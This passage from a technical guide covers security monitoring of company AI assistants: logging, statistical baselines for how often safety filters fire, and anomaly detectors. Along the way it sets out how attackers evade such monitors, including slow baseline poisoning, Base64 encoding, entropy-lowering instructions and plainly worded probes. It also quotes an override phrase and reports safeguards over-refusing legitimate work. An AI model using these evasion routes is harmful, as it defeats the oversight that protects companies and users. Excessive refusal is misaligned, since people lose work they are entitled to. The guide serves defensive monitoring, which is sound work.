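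The difference in volume is large for agents, because the application sends the whole accumulated text to the model at every step. Suppose each of the company's 10,000 daily requests takes five model calls, each with 20,000 tokens (about 80 kilobytes) of text. Full logging would produce 4 gigabytes a day, or 720 gigabytes over 180 days. Metadata, at 2 kilobytes per call, would take up 100 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes over the same period. Disk space is cheap, but many SIEM vendors charge by the volume of data they take in. Storing each message once, rather than again at every step, removes most of the extra volume.

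The leak risk is harder to reduce. Developers paste configuration files with working passwords into assistants, and a full log collects them in one place for an intruder to search. Software can mask strings that look like keys before the system writes the record, but it won't recognise a password in an ordinary sentence. A newer risk is that, if analysts use an AI assistant to read the logs, an injection stored in a prompt may reach that assistant.

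For most companies, the best compromise is to send metadata on every request to the SIEM and keep the text in a separate encrypted store for a few weeks. Each SIEM event includes a reference to the text, and the company keeps the text for longer if an alert fires. Before deleting the text, the system can calculate what later detection will need, such as risk scores, the language and the refusal label.

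### Protecting the log and the people in it

Ayenson recommends sending hashed user identifiers to the model provider, so that the provider can recognise an abusive user without receiving a name. If the hash is an ordinary one, anyone with the staff list could hash all 500 names at the company and match the results to the identifiers in under a second. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this if the company stores the key away from the logs. Each user's identifier has to stay the same for as long as the company needs that user's history, and changing the key would give every user a new identifier with no history.

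Pseudonymised logs are still personal data for a company that holds the key. Guidance on AI agents from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends pseudonymisation, access policies and limits on how long an agent's memory keeps data, according to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* adds that organisations must be able to find personal information in prompts and intermediate data when someone asks to see or erase it. A small group therefore needs access to the key, and the company needs a record of each use. Analysts can work from metadata by default and ask a second person to approve access to the text.

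Keeping metadata for six months is long enough to catch slow attacks. Darktrace could flag an unfamiliar type of call only because it had three months of earlier activity to compare it with, and a memory planted by an attacker may take weeks to have an effect.

An intruder who controls the application may also try to edit the log. The first protection is to write the log to a separate account where the application can add records but not change or delete them. The second is a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the previous record, so any later edit breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. If the chain covers a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself, the company can erase a person's text without breaking the chain.

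### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for screening job applicants but not normally a general office assistant. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months (text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for the same minimum period, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

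None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Older guides may still give August 2026 as the start date. Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

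A company could meet Article 12 and still lack most of what a SOC needs. The article sets out general purposes for logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, and lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention filter scores or tool arguments. The rules for banks and other financial firms, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), are closer to security practice. They require firms to protect logs from tampering and deletion, detect logging failures and synchronise their clocks. Each firm must set its own retention period based on its security objectives and its reasons for recording the events.

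### Common gaps

Some traffic never reaches the gateway. A developer may call a model directly to save time, or a thief may do so with a stolen key. If the gateway has its own credential, the company can search the cloud provider's audit log for model calls made with any other credential. This search doesn't reveal employees who use personal chatbot accounts in a browser, because the company's only record of that use is its network log.

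When agents share an account, one agent's misuse can look like another's normal work. Suppose one agent processes invoices, another sorts job applications, and both use the same service account. The account normally opens both kinds of file, so if a prompt injection makes the invoice agent read job applications, the tool server's log shows nothing unusual. Each agent needs its own credential and should pass on the identity of the user it is working for. Even then, the actions of agents that exist for only a few minutes are hard to attribute.

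Tools built to monitor performance often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure average delay. If a tool keeps one trace in ten at random, an attack that fits in a single trace has a 90% chance of going unrecorded. Security logging has to cover every request, even if that means storing less about each one.

Many logs also omit the filter's version. If the supplier updates the filter overnight and it starts to fire on 1% of requests instead of 0.5%, the SOC gets 100 triggers a day instead of 50. Because they are spread across all users, the rise could look like an attack from many accounts at once. If each record includes the version, an analyst can see within minutes that the rise began with the update. A new model version can likewise increase refusals, so the log needs the model version too.

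## Setting a baseline for how often filters fire

Attackers who try several wordings usually set off the filter before one passes, so a rise in the trigger rate can reveal an attacker whom the filter eventually failed to stop. Attackers set off a weaker filter fewer times before succeeding, so it provides less evidence of the attacks it misses. Suppose each new wording independently has a 10% chance of passing. Attackers then set off the filter nine times on average before succeeding, and 73% of them (0.9³) set it off at least three times. If the chance is 46%, the share of attacks that Alshammari and Alsaleh's keyword filter missed, only 16% do.

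Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances improve as they go, but they still often fail against a strong filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newest version and found one serious break, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Finding it took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. If only one in twenty of those attempts had set off the filter, the log would hold about 170 triggers. Testers broke an earlier version 13 times in 695,000 attempts. Paid testers have no reason to avoid detection, so a real attacker may leave fewer traces per success.

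The trigger rate is least useful against jailbreaks that work on the first or second try. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a severity scale that scores these higher than techniques that need many retries.

### Choosing what to count

The hypothetical company's filter fires on 0.5% of 10,000 daily requests, or 50 times a day. The company can count those triggers in total, or separately for each user, application, filter category (jailbreaks, personal data and so on) or tenant, which is a customer organisation on a shared service. An attack stands out more in a smaller group. If one application normally produces five of the 50 triggers, 15 extra ones are nearly seven standard deviations above its usual count but only about two above the company's. However, each group monitored adds another chance of a false alarm. A chapter of a Chinese-language guide to AI security, *异常检测与告警*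 ("Anomaly Detection and Alerting"), recommends at least a separate baseline for each kind of application, because a content-moderation tool and a customer-service assistant normally refuse requests at very different rates.

The number of times filters fire for a user or account is a better reason to investigate than to block. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, accounts caught by its safety checks could regain access to one of its coding models by joining a vetting programme. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

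The length of the counting window matters as much as the unit. If the 50 triggers fall evenly over ten working hours, the company expects five an hour and would see 15 or more in an hour by chance only about once in 440 working days. An attacker who sets off the filter 15 times in one hour would therefore stand out in the hourly count, but the day's total of about 65 would look normal. Daily counts are better at catching an attacker who spreads the same number of attempts over a day, so it makes sense to run both.

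Weekends and public holidays need a baseline separate from the one for working days. Suppose the company handles 1,000 requests on a Saturday and expects five triggers. Forty triggers would be eight times the expected number, but still far below any limit suitable for a Tuesday.

The company then needs a learning period in which the monitor runs in shadow mode, recording verdicts without alerting anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) illustrates the need with a monitor that checked an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated text. On its first production run, a rule against repeated text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing.

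Four weeks is a sensible minimum for the baseline. It gives 20 working days, which is enough to estimate a daily average of 50 triggers to within about 1.6, but only eight weekend days. The data should come from the company's own traffic. Alshammari and Alsaleh and *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) both warn that results from a test set full of deliberate attacks do not describe production traffic.

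### Testing the daily total

The simplest test is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's trigger rate and the baseline. For x triggers in n requests and a baseline rate p:

z = (x/n − p) / √(p(1−p)/n)

Dividing the number of filter triggers by the number of requests corrects for busy days. With a baseline of 0.5%, 65 triggers in 10,000 requests give a z-score of 2.1, but 65 in 12,000 give only 0.6.

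On a normal day the count has a standard deviation, σ, of √(np(1−p)), or about 7. An alert set three standard deviations above the average fires above 71 triggers, which happens by chance about once in 500 days. If an attacker adds 15 triggers a day, the average rises from 50 to 65. Any single day then looks only slightly busy, and the count stays under the limit on about four days in five.

Two other methods add up the evidence over several days. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average in which recent days count for more:

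E_t = λx_t + (1−λ)E_{t−1}

x_t is the count on day t, and λ is the weight on the newest day. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limit can be lower, at 3σ√(λ/(2−λ)) above the baseline. With λ = 0.2, the limit is about 57 triggers instead of 71.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up each day's excess over the baseline:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k, usually 0.5, is the part of each day's excess that the method ignores. On ordinary days it pulls the sum back towards zero, and the sum never goes below zero. An alarm goes off when S passes a limit h, usually 5. An attacker who adds 15 triggers a day raises z by about 2.1, so the sum grows by about 1.6 a day and passes 5 on about the fourth day. One possible run of four days looks like this:

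| Day | Triggers | z (limit 3) | EWMA (limit 57) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1.6 | 52.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 68 | 2.6 | 55.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 62 | 1.7 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 69 | 2.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |

No single day reaches the three-sigma limit, but the EWMA and the CUSUM both raise an alarm on day 4. In theory the CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about once in 940 days, so here it detects the rise sooner than the daily limit and with fewer false alarms. The daily limit is still worth keeping, because a burst of 60 extra triggers should cause an alert the same day. The EWMA and the CUSUM perform about equally well for a steady rise of this size, but the EWMA is easier to explain to an analyst because its units are triggers.

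An alarm that takes four days comes too late to stop an attacker who succeeds on the first day. The daily total is mainly useful for finding persistent, low-level probing. An alarm also doesn't show who is responsible, so the company has to count by user to find out.

### Counting triggers for one user

An average user sends 20 requests a day, so the expected number of triggers is 0.1. A z-score is useless at such small numbers, and the company should calculate the probability directly. If each request has a 0.5% chance of setting off the filter, the chance that a user sets it off three or more times in a day is:

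P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − Σ C(20, i) × 0.005^i × 0.995^(20−i), for i = 0 to 2

This comes to about 0.00013. With 500 users, it would produce one chance alert every 15 days, which any SOC can handle. A threshold of two triggers would flag about two innocent users a day.

The calculation wrongly assumes that every user has the same chance of setting off the filter and that each request is independent of the last. Vaughan (2026) collected complaints about false blocks in OpenAI's Codex coding tool and found that they came disproportionately from security professionals, infrastructure engineers and others whose work uses security vocabulary. Complaints are not a random sample, but the pattern fits a filter that looks for text about attacks. Triggers can also cluster by organisation. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a safeguard that limited help with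 developing AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% or more of their requests.

Suppose 25 of the company's 500 users work in security or infrastructure and produce half of the 50 daily triggers. Their trigger rate is 5%, and each has a 7.5% chance of reaching three triggers on any given day. The company would get about two false alerts a day instead of one every 15 days, and nearly all would be about those 25 people.

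A separate baseline for each user solves this for heavy users but fails for everyone else, because a few dozen requests are far too few to estimate a rate of 0.5%. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that stops users from reaching data they have no right to see. The guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless simulated requests, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.22%, which would mean 22 false triggers a day on the company's traffic. For a user with no triggers in 20 requests, a similar calculation gives an upper bound of about 16%.

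The usual remedy is to pool, which means starting each user at the average rate and moving away from it as evidence builds up:

estimated rate = (a + triggers) / (a + b + requests)

The constants a and b set each user's starting point. With a = 2 and b = 398, every user begins as if they had already sent 400 requests and set off the filter twice, a rate of 0.5%, the same as the company's. A new employee with one trigger in 20 requests then gets an estimate of 0.7% instead of the raw 5%. A security engineer with 100 triggers in 2,000 requests gets 4.3%, because 2,000 requests are enough to outweigh the starting point. At that rate, the engineer would set off the filter three times in a day by chance about one day in 20, and it would take six triggers to be as unlikely as three are for the average user.

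If the company knows people's roles, it can instead set each person's starting baseline to the average for their role. Otherwise, a new security engineer would look suspicious for weeks. However, an attacker who takes over the engineer's account could also trigger filters more often without standing out, so accounts with high baselines need other checks, such as the sign-in address.

Innocent users also distort the daily total, because they often resend a blocked request with small changes. If triggers came in groups of three, the average would still be 50 a day, but the standard deviation would be about 12 instead of 7, and the count would pass 71 on about one day in 20. The company should therefore measure the standard deviation during its own learning period and use the formula only as a check. If the measured figure is much larger than the formula's, the triggers are clustering, and counting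 each user at most once an hour removes much of the effect.

### Published trigger rates

Few operators publish how often their filters fire on real traffic, and those that do count different things.

The most detailed figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran their newest system in shadow mode on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier version had refused. An increase too small to be statistically significant in a test can still account for most of a day's triggers. Anthropic described the increase in refusals from its first classifiers as not statistically significant, but a rate of 0.38% would mean 38 triggers a day on the hypothetical company's traffic.

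In the newest system, a lightweight check on all traffic passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a more compute-intensive classifier that helps decide whether to refuse. Escalations and refusals are both worth logging. At 10,000 requests a day, the company would see 550 escalations but only five refusals. An attacker who keeps getting past the classifier would show up only in the escalations, and 15 extra a day would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation of about 23.

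Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because a session contains many requests. If each session had 20 independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Anthropic had deliberately set these filters to catch harmless requests near the boundary, and they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model.

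*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that its filter for AI agents wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate requests in production. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a detector called Nous that ran in shadow mode beside an existing set of rules for 11 days and 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 161 calls (0.5%) that the rules had passed. Its developer judged four of them to be false alarms and, after checking a sample, the rest to be real problems. This split is less reliable than the total because the developer did the checking personally and knew Nous's verdicts.

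| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Queries flagged for refusal, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Exchanges sent to the second stage | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 sessions with at least one trigger, June 2026 | Under 5% |
| *Persona Guardrail* | Legitimate requests blocked | Under 1% |
| *Owner-Harm* | Calls flagged beyond those the old rules caught | 0.5% |

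A company cannot use this table as its own baseline, because the rate depends heavily on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing firm Vals AI, which let a second model answer whenever Fable 5's safeguards fired. On graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted those cases as failures, so the safeguards must have fired on at least 37% of the questions. The same change lowered the score on the firm's overall index by only 0.22 points.

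Even a filter carefully calibrated on public data doesn't fire at exactly the same rate in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

### Changes that no attacker caused

Suppliers change their filters often, and each change can move the trigger rate by more than an attack would. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. After that update, a hospital using the model would have seen a steep fall in triggers even if its staff's requests had not changed.

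Switching models has the same effect. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic expected that model's cybersecurity filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On one coding benchmark, the share of tasks that set off the safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, as Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Fable model, Fable 5.1, says its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

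If the hypothetical company's rate fell by 85%, from 50 triggers a day to 7.5, the old upper limit of 71 would be too high, because an attacker could add 60 triggers a day without reaching it. The company should keep a separate baseline for each combination of filter version and model version, and restart the CUSUM at zero when either changes. *Persona Guardrail* treats each new version of its filter as a configuration change that a colleague must review, which gives an analyst a dated list of changes to compare with the trigger count.

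Restarting the baseline from nothing after each filter update works only if updates are rare. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor updated to deal with 14 new threats between April and June 2026, or about one every six or seven days. With six days of data, the estimate of a true average of 50 triggers a day could easily be off by three. If it were three too low, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every two months instead of every two and a half years.

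Running the old and new versions side by side for a few days avoids most of this. Both versions judge the same requests, so the company can measure the difference between them and adjust the old baseline by it. Alternatively, the company can run the new version over the few weeks of full text it keeps and calculate what the baseline would have been. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks that span many requests and partly to identify false positives.

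Each of Sangfor's updates responded to a threat that the previous version had missed in live customer traffic, so a rise in triggers after an update may come from attackers who were already there. If the new version also fires on stored requests that the same accounts sent last month, the attack began before the update.

New detectors also change the count. Nous would have added about 15 flags a day to the old rules' total, as many as the attacker adds in the worked example. The simplest precaution is to count each detector's flags separately.

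A jump in refusals without a version change deserves more attention. The SIEM vendor Elastic (2025) suggests that if a model abruptly refuses certain types of question, it may have been poisoned, meaning that an attacker tampered with its training data. An unannounced update by the model's supplier is a much more common explanation, and asking the supplier will usually settle it.

### When the rate falls

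A company that watches only for increases in how often its filters fire will miss a filter that has stopped working, perhaps because a new release of the application sends requests around it. It will also miss an attacker who has found wording that gets past the filters.

The CUSUM can also detect falls in the count by adding −z_t − k each day. If the whole filter fails and the count drops from 50 to zero, the alarm is immediate. If the filter fails for only one application that normally produces ten triggers a day, the total falls to 40, and the CUSUM takes about six days to raise an alarm. A separate count for that application would reveal the failure on the first day, because the chance of seeing no triggers when the average is ten is about 1 in 22,000.

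Filters that rarely fire are harder to check in this way. A filter that fires five times a day on average will, by chance, not fire at all on about one day in 150. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* didn't fire for 26 days, and nobody could have told from that alone whether it was working. To solve this, the company can send a known attack through the filter every hour from a dedicated test account and alert if the filter doesn't fire. It has to leave the test account out of the baseline.

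A test attack shows that the filter runs but not that it stops new attacks. In *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Datadog, Sobolik and George recommend running separate evaluators over recorded requests to find injection attempts, then checking how the guardrails handled them. If the evaluators find as many attempts as before but the filter fires less often, more attacks are getting through.

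When a user triggers the filter repeatedly and then stops, they may have found a way past it. Suppose six of a user's first 12 requests trigger the filter and none of the next 12 do. If the rate were still one in two, the chance of 12 requests in a row without a trigger would be about 1 in 4,000, so something has changed. Usually the user has given up and gone back to ordinary work. An analyst can check by reading the first few requests after the last trigger to see whether they pursue the same subject in different words. This takes a few minutes, and the answer to one of those requests may contain what an attacker was after.

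### Attacks inside the baseline

A baseline records what was usual in the learning period, including any attack that was already going on. If an attacker adds 15 triggers a day throughout the four weeks, the company will take 65 a day as normal and notice nothing until the attacker stops.

An occasional attacker mainly inflates the standard deviation. Suppose that on five of the 20 working days, an attacker adds 60 triggers. The average rises to 65 and the standard deviation rises from 7 to about 27, which puts the three-sigma limit at about 146. The same attack, at 110 triggers a day, would then go unnoticed.

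The median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) are much less sensitive to a few extreme days. In this example, the median is about 53. Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gives about 11 here. The limit is then about 86, and all five attack days exceed it. The method fails if the attacker is active on more than half of the days.

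No statistic can fix a baseline that contains a constant attack, so somebody has to read some of the underlying triggers. The learning period yields about 1,000, too many to read closely, but it is manageable to read those from the 20 users with the most triggers. Most of these users will be security staff, and the company needs a list of them anyway to set their starting rates. After that, the company should exclude from the baseline any activity that an analyst has confirmed as an attack. If it excluded every day that raised an alarm, the baseline would keep falling, because most of those alarms are false.

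Baselines also have to follow real changes in how people work, so most systems recalculate them over a moving window. *异常检测与告警* suggests 7 or 30 days. Axelsson's warning about attackers who gradually train a detector applies here, because the average of the last 30 days lags about 15 days behind the present. If an attacker raises the number of daily triggers by one every four or five days, today's count is never more than about 3.5 above the moving average, which is within the CUSUM's allowance of half a standard deviation. After a year, the attacker could be setting off the filter 80 extra times a day without causing a sustained signal.

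A 7-day window makes this worse because the baseline catches up faster. A fixed reference solves most of this problem. The company keeps the baseline from the original learning period, adjusts it for filter updates, and compares the moving baseline with it every month. If the two differ by more than, say, 10%, an analyst checks which users account for the difference before accepting the new figure. A rise spread over hundreds of people probably means they have started using the assistant for something new, but if it comes from three accounts, their conversations are worth reading in full.

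## Finding unusual requests with anomaly models

A limit on the trigger rate uses one signal, but some attacks change several signals slightly. Suppose a request to the hypothetical company's assistant is one standard deviation longer than average. The answer takes 2.5 standard deviations longer than usual, its text is 2.5 standard deviations more scrambled than usual, and the request's risk score is two standard deviations above average. None of these would exceed a three-sigma limit, but together they are unusual. If the company tracked seven such signals, and they varied independently along a bell curve, only about 1.4% of harmless requests would be as far from the average as this one.

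An anomaly model learns from harmless traffic which combinations of request features are normal, then gives each new request a single anomaly score. The number of alerts is a problem, because flagging 1.4% of 10,000 daily requests produces 140 alerts a day.

### Training a one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around examples of normal activity and flags whatever falls outside it. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) proposed the method as a way to find a simple region that a new point from the same source would fall outside with no more than a chosen probability, ν (nu).

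The company first has to describe each interaction as a set of numbers, or features. Alshammari and Alsaleh, who built such a model for a chatbot's logs, used seven:

- the token count
- the entropy of the answer
- whether the model refused
- the response time
- the number of suspicious keywords
- a score from an external detector
- a risk score, which they don't define

Entropy, measured in bits, is low for repetitive text and high for scrambled or encoded text. The paper uses a cut-off of 4.2 bits but doesn't define the unit of text it measured entropy over. A company copying that cut-off would need to know the unit, because the letters of ordinary English already average about 4.2 bits each.

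The next step, standardisation, converts each feature to the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training data. If harmless requests average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, a 1,000-token request gets a value of 2. Without this step, a difference of 600 tokens would far outweigh a difference of half a bit of entropy. Yes-or-no features need care. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests, the refusal flag has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a refused request sits about seven standard deviations away from an answered one.

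The model then needs a measure of how alike two interactions are. The usual choice is the radial basis function kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Two identical interactions score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they differ more. With γ = 0.1, the value used in the study, two interactions score 0.50 if they differ by one standard deviation on all seven features, and 0.002 if they differ by three. A larger γ pulls the boundary tighter around the training examples. There is no exact formula for choosing γ, according to *Novelty and Outlier Detection* in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

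Training solves this problem for N harmless interactions:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σ ξ_i − ρ

subject to w·φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here φ(x) is an interaction's position in a space that the kernel defines, and w·φ(x) is its normality score. The threshold is ρ, and ξ_i is the amount by which training interaction i falls below it. The first term keeps the boundary simple, and the second penalises shortfalls. The −ρ term favours a high threshold, which stops the region classed as normal from growing to include everything.

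The formula also shows that ν is an upper limit on the share of training data outside the boundary. Alshammari and Alsaleh set ν = 0.05 and N = 1,200, so νN = 60, and each unit of shortfall adds 1/60 to the total being minimised. Suppose 70 training interactions lay below the pass mark. Lowering ρ by a small amount would raise the last term by that amount but reduce the second by 70/60 of it. The total would therefore keep falling as ρ was lowered, until no more than 60 interactions, or 5% of the training data, were left below the pass mark.

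To score a new request, the model compares it with the training interactions:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ

Training sets the weights α_i, which add up to 1. Only interactions on or outside the boundary have a weight above zero, so the score is a weighted average of the similarities to those interactions, minus the pass mark. A negative score normally means an anomaly, but the operator can move the threshold. Alshammari and Alsaleh chose theirs by cross-validation. They trained the model on four-fifths of the harmless data, counted false alarms on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. They accepted a false-positive rate of up to 15%.

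This choice matters most. If live traffic resembled the training data, ν = 0.05 with the normal threshold would flag up to 5% of harmless requests, or 500 a day at the company. The refusal flag adds to the problem because the boundary can exclude up to 60 of 1,200 interactions, which is enough to leave out all 24 refusals. The model may therefore flag nearly every refused request.

The training data also has to be clean. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the one-class SVM is sensitive to outliers, so a few attacks in the learning period can stretch the boundary to include them. Training time grows at least with the square of the number of requests, so training on the company's 200,000 requests from four working weeks takes some 28,000 times as long as training on 1,200. A linear version of the method avoids most of this increase.

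### Isolation forests and text embeddings

An isolation forest, described in Liu, Ting and Zhou's *Isolation Forest* (2008), separates anomalies directly, without modelling normal activity. Each tree picks a random feature, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on both parts. A request of 50,000 tokens among requests of about 400 will usually end up alone after a split or two, while an ordinary request needs many more. The score is the average number of splits across all the trees, and a low score means an anomaly.

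This method needs no standardisation or kernel, and it is less affected by a few attacks in the training data. However, it assumes that those attacks are scattered. If a program sent thousands of nearly identical malicious requests during the learning period, they would form a dense cluster and look normal.

Both methods can work on metadata. A third approach uses the text itself, which a separate model converts into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector measures how far a new prompt lies from harmless ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 harmless prompts and three embedding models. For each model, it calculated four measures of how well a new prompt fits among its nearest neighbours. It then fitted either a one-class SVM or a mixture of bell curves to the resulting 12 numbers.

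The choice of distance measure makes a large difference. Straight-line distance from the average treats every direction alike, whereas the Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much harmless text varies in each direction. In a comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance ranked a toxic text as more unusual than a safe one 94% of the time, compared with 73% for straight-line distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also uses the Mahalanobis distance and sets its threshold from the scores of normal training prompts.

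With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, Ganguly and colleagues' one-class SVM flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on one benchmark of offensive language and 3.5% on another. The best competing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. These are strong results, but both benchmarks consist of social media posts, while the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well by separating the two genres. Even a false-positive rate of 2.0% would mean about 200 false alarms a day at the company.

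Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from typical language to work. Some do, but an attacker can ask a polite question about the payroll folder in typical language, and a team starting an unfamiliar project can ask a harmless question in unusual language.

Encoded text is a particular weakness of embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes an embedding-based classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples. It detected all 60 prompts with random-looking tokens added, but only 7 of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, a common encoding. It caught all 100 after the developers added a step to decode prompts first. Decoding helps only with encodings the developers thought of, which is a reason to combine embeddings with features such as entropy.

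Another approach, *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), measures how far a prompt's embedding has moved from that of a harmless version. This suits applications with fixed templates, where a harmless version exists, better than open-ended assistants.

One advantage of embeddings is that the company can score a prompt before the model answers it. Alshammari and Alsaleh rejected them because they would add 200 to 500 milliseconds to each request. Ganguly and colleagues got the overhead below 6% by running their detector on the same hardware as the model, which only companies that host their own model can do.

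### A SIEM with rules and a one-class model

The study by Alshammari and Alsaleh comes closest to the arrangement a SOC would use. They placed a gateway in front of Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 Mini and sent its logs to Elastic's SIEM. A keyword filter at the gateway screened prompts, four SIEM rules looked for patterns within 60 seconds, and the one-class SVM scored each interaction separately.

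The SVM was trained on 1,200 harmless interactions from the gateway. The test used 1,100 different prompts, 900 malicious and 200 harmless, and added the layers one at a time.

| Layers in use | Attacks caught, of 900 | Recall | False alarms, of 200 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 54% | 6 | 3% |
| Filter and rules | 567 | 63% | 14 | 7% |
| Filter, rules and one-class SVM | 729 | 81% | 22 | 11% |

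The filter alone missed 414 attacks. The rules and the SVM caught 243 of them:

| Rule or model | When it fires | Extra attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword burst | A session contains more than three phrases such as "override system prompt" | 28 |
| Refusal deviation | A session's refusal rate is more than two standard deviations from the baseline | 41 |
| Token spike | The token count exceeds 1.5 times the rolling median | 7 |
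| Provenance anomaly | A high-risk document source appears in more than two sessions | 5 |
| One-class SVM | The combination of features falls outside the boundary | 162 |

The token rule looks like a poor trade-off. It caught seven attacks, and it would fire on anyone who pastes in a long document. The paper doesn't report false alarms for individual rules, so we can't check this. The provenance rule relies on a list of sources already used in attacks, so it misses attacks from new sources.

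The SVM did best, but a simple rule may be enough to catch much of what it added. In about 120 of the cases that only the SVM caught (74%), the answer had an entropy above 4.2 bits and took at least 1.8 standard deviations longer than average. A single SIEM rule with those two conditions would have caught them too. Nobody knows how many harmless requests that rule would flag. Alshammari and Alsaleh also didn't test the SVM without the other layers, so we can't tell from their study how much the rules contribute once the SVM is running.

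The SVM also cut the average time to detection from 4.1 seconds with the rules to 2.3 seconds, because it doesn't have to wait for a pattern to build up over several requests. However, analysts would often see the alert much later. Under the proposed plan for daily operation, events flagged by both a rule and the SVM go to an analyst at once, while medium-risk events wait for a daily review. Most of the 162 attacks that only the SVM caught could therefore go unreviewed until the next morning.

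All three layers together still missed 171 attacks. A review of 30 of these found two main patterns. Some were phrased as ordinary technical questions, such as how an SQL injection works, and produced answers of normal length at normal speed. In others, the prompt included an instruction such as "respond with minimal punctuation", which lowered the entropy of the answer from a typical 4.8 bits to 2.1.

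### The real number of false alarms

At 10,000 requests a day, Alshammari and Alsaleh's 11% false-positive rate would produce about 1,100 false alerts a day, or 33,000 a month. That is 300 times their estimate of about 110 a month.

The paper's case for deployment depends on the smaller number, 110 false alerts a month. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 27.5 hours a month, which the paper argues would be justified by preventing a single breach costing $500,000 to $2 million. At 1,100 false alerts a day, the reviews take 275 hours a day, the full working day of 34 analysts. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, that is about $495,000 a month, so the system would have to prevent a breach every one to four months to cover the cost of reviewing false alerts.

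The same correction changes precision. With one attack per 1,000 requests, as before, the company faces ten a day:

| Layers in use | Real attacks flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 5.4 | 300 | 1.8% |
| Filter and rules | 6.3 | 699 | 0.9% |
| Filter, rules and one-class SVM | 8.1 | 1,099 | 0.7% |

The study measured 97% precision on its attack-heavy test set. It includes a warning that analysts' workload would depend on a company's own volume, so the slip in the monthly figure is odd.

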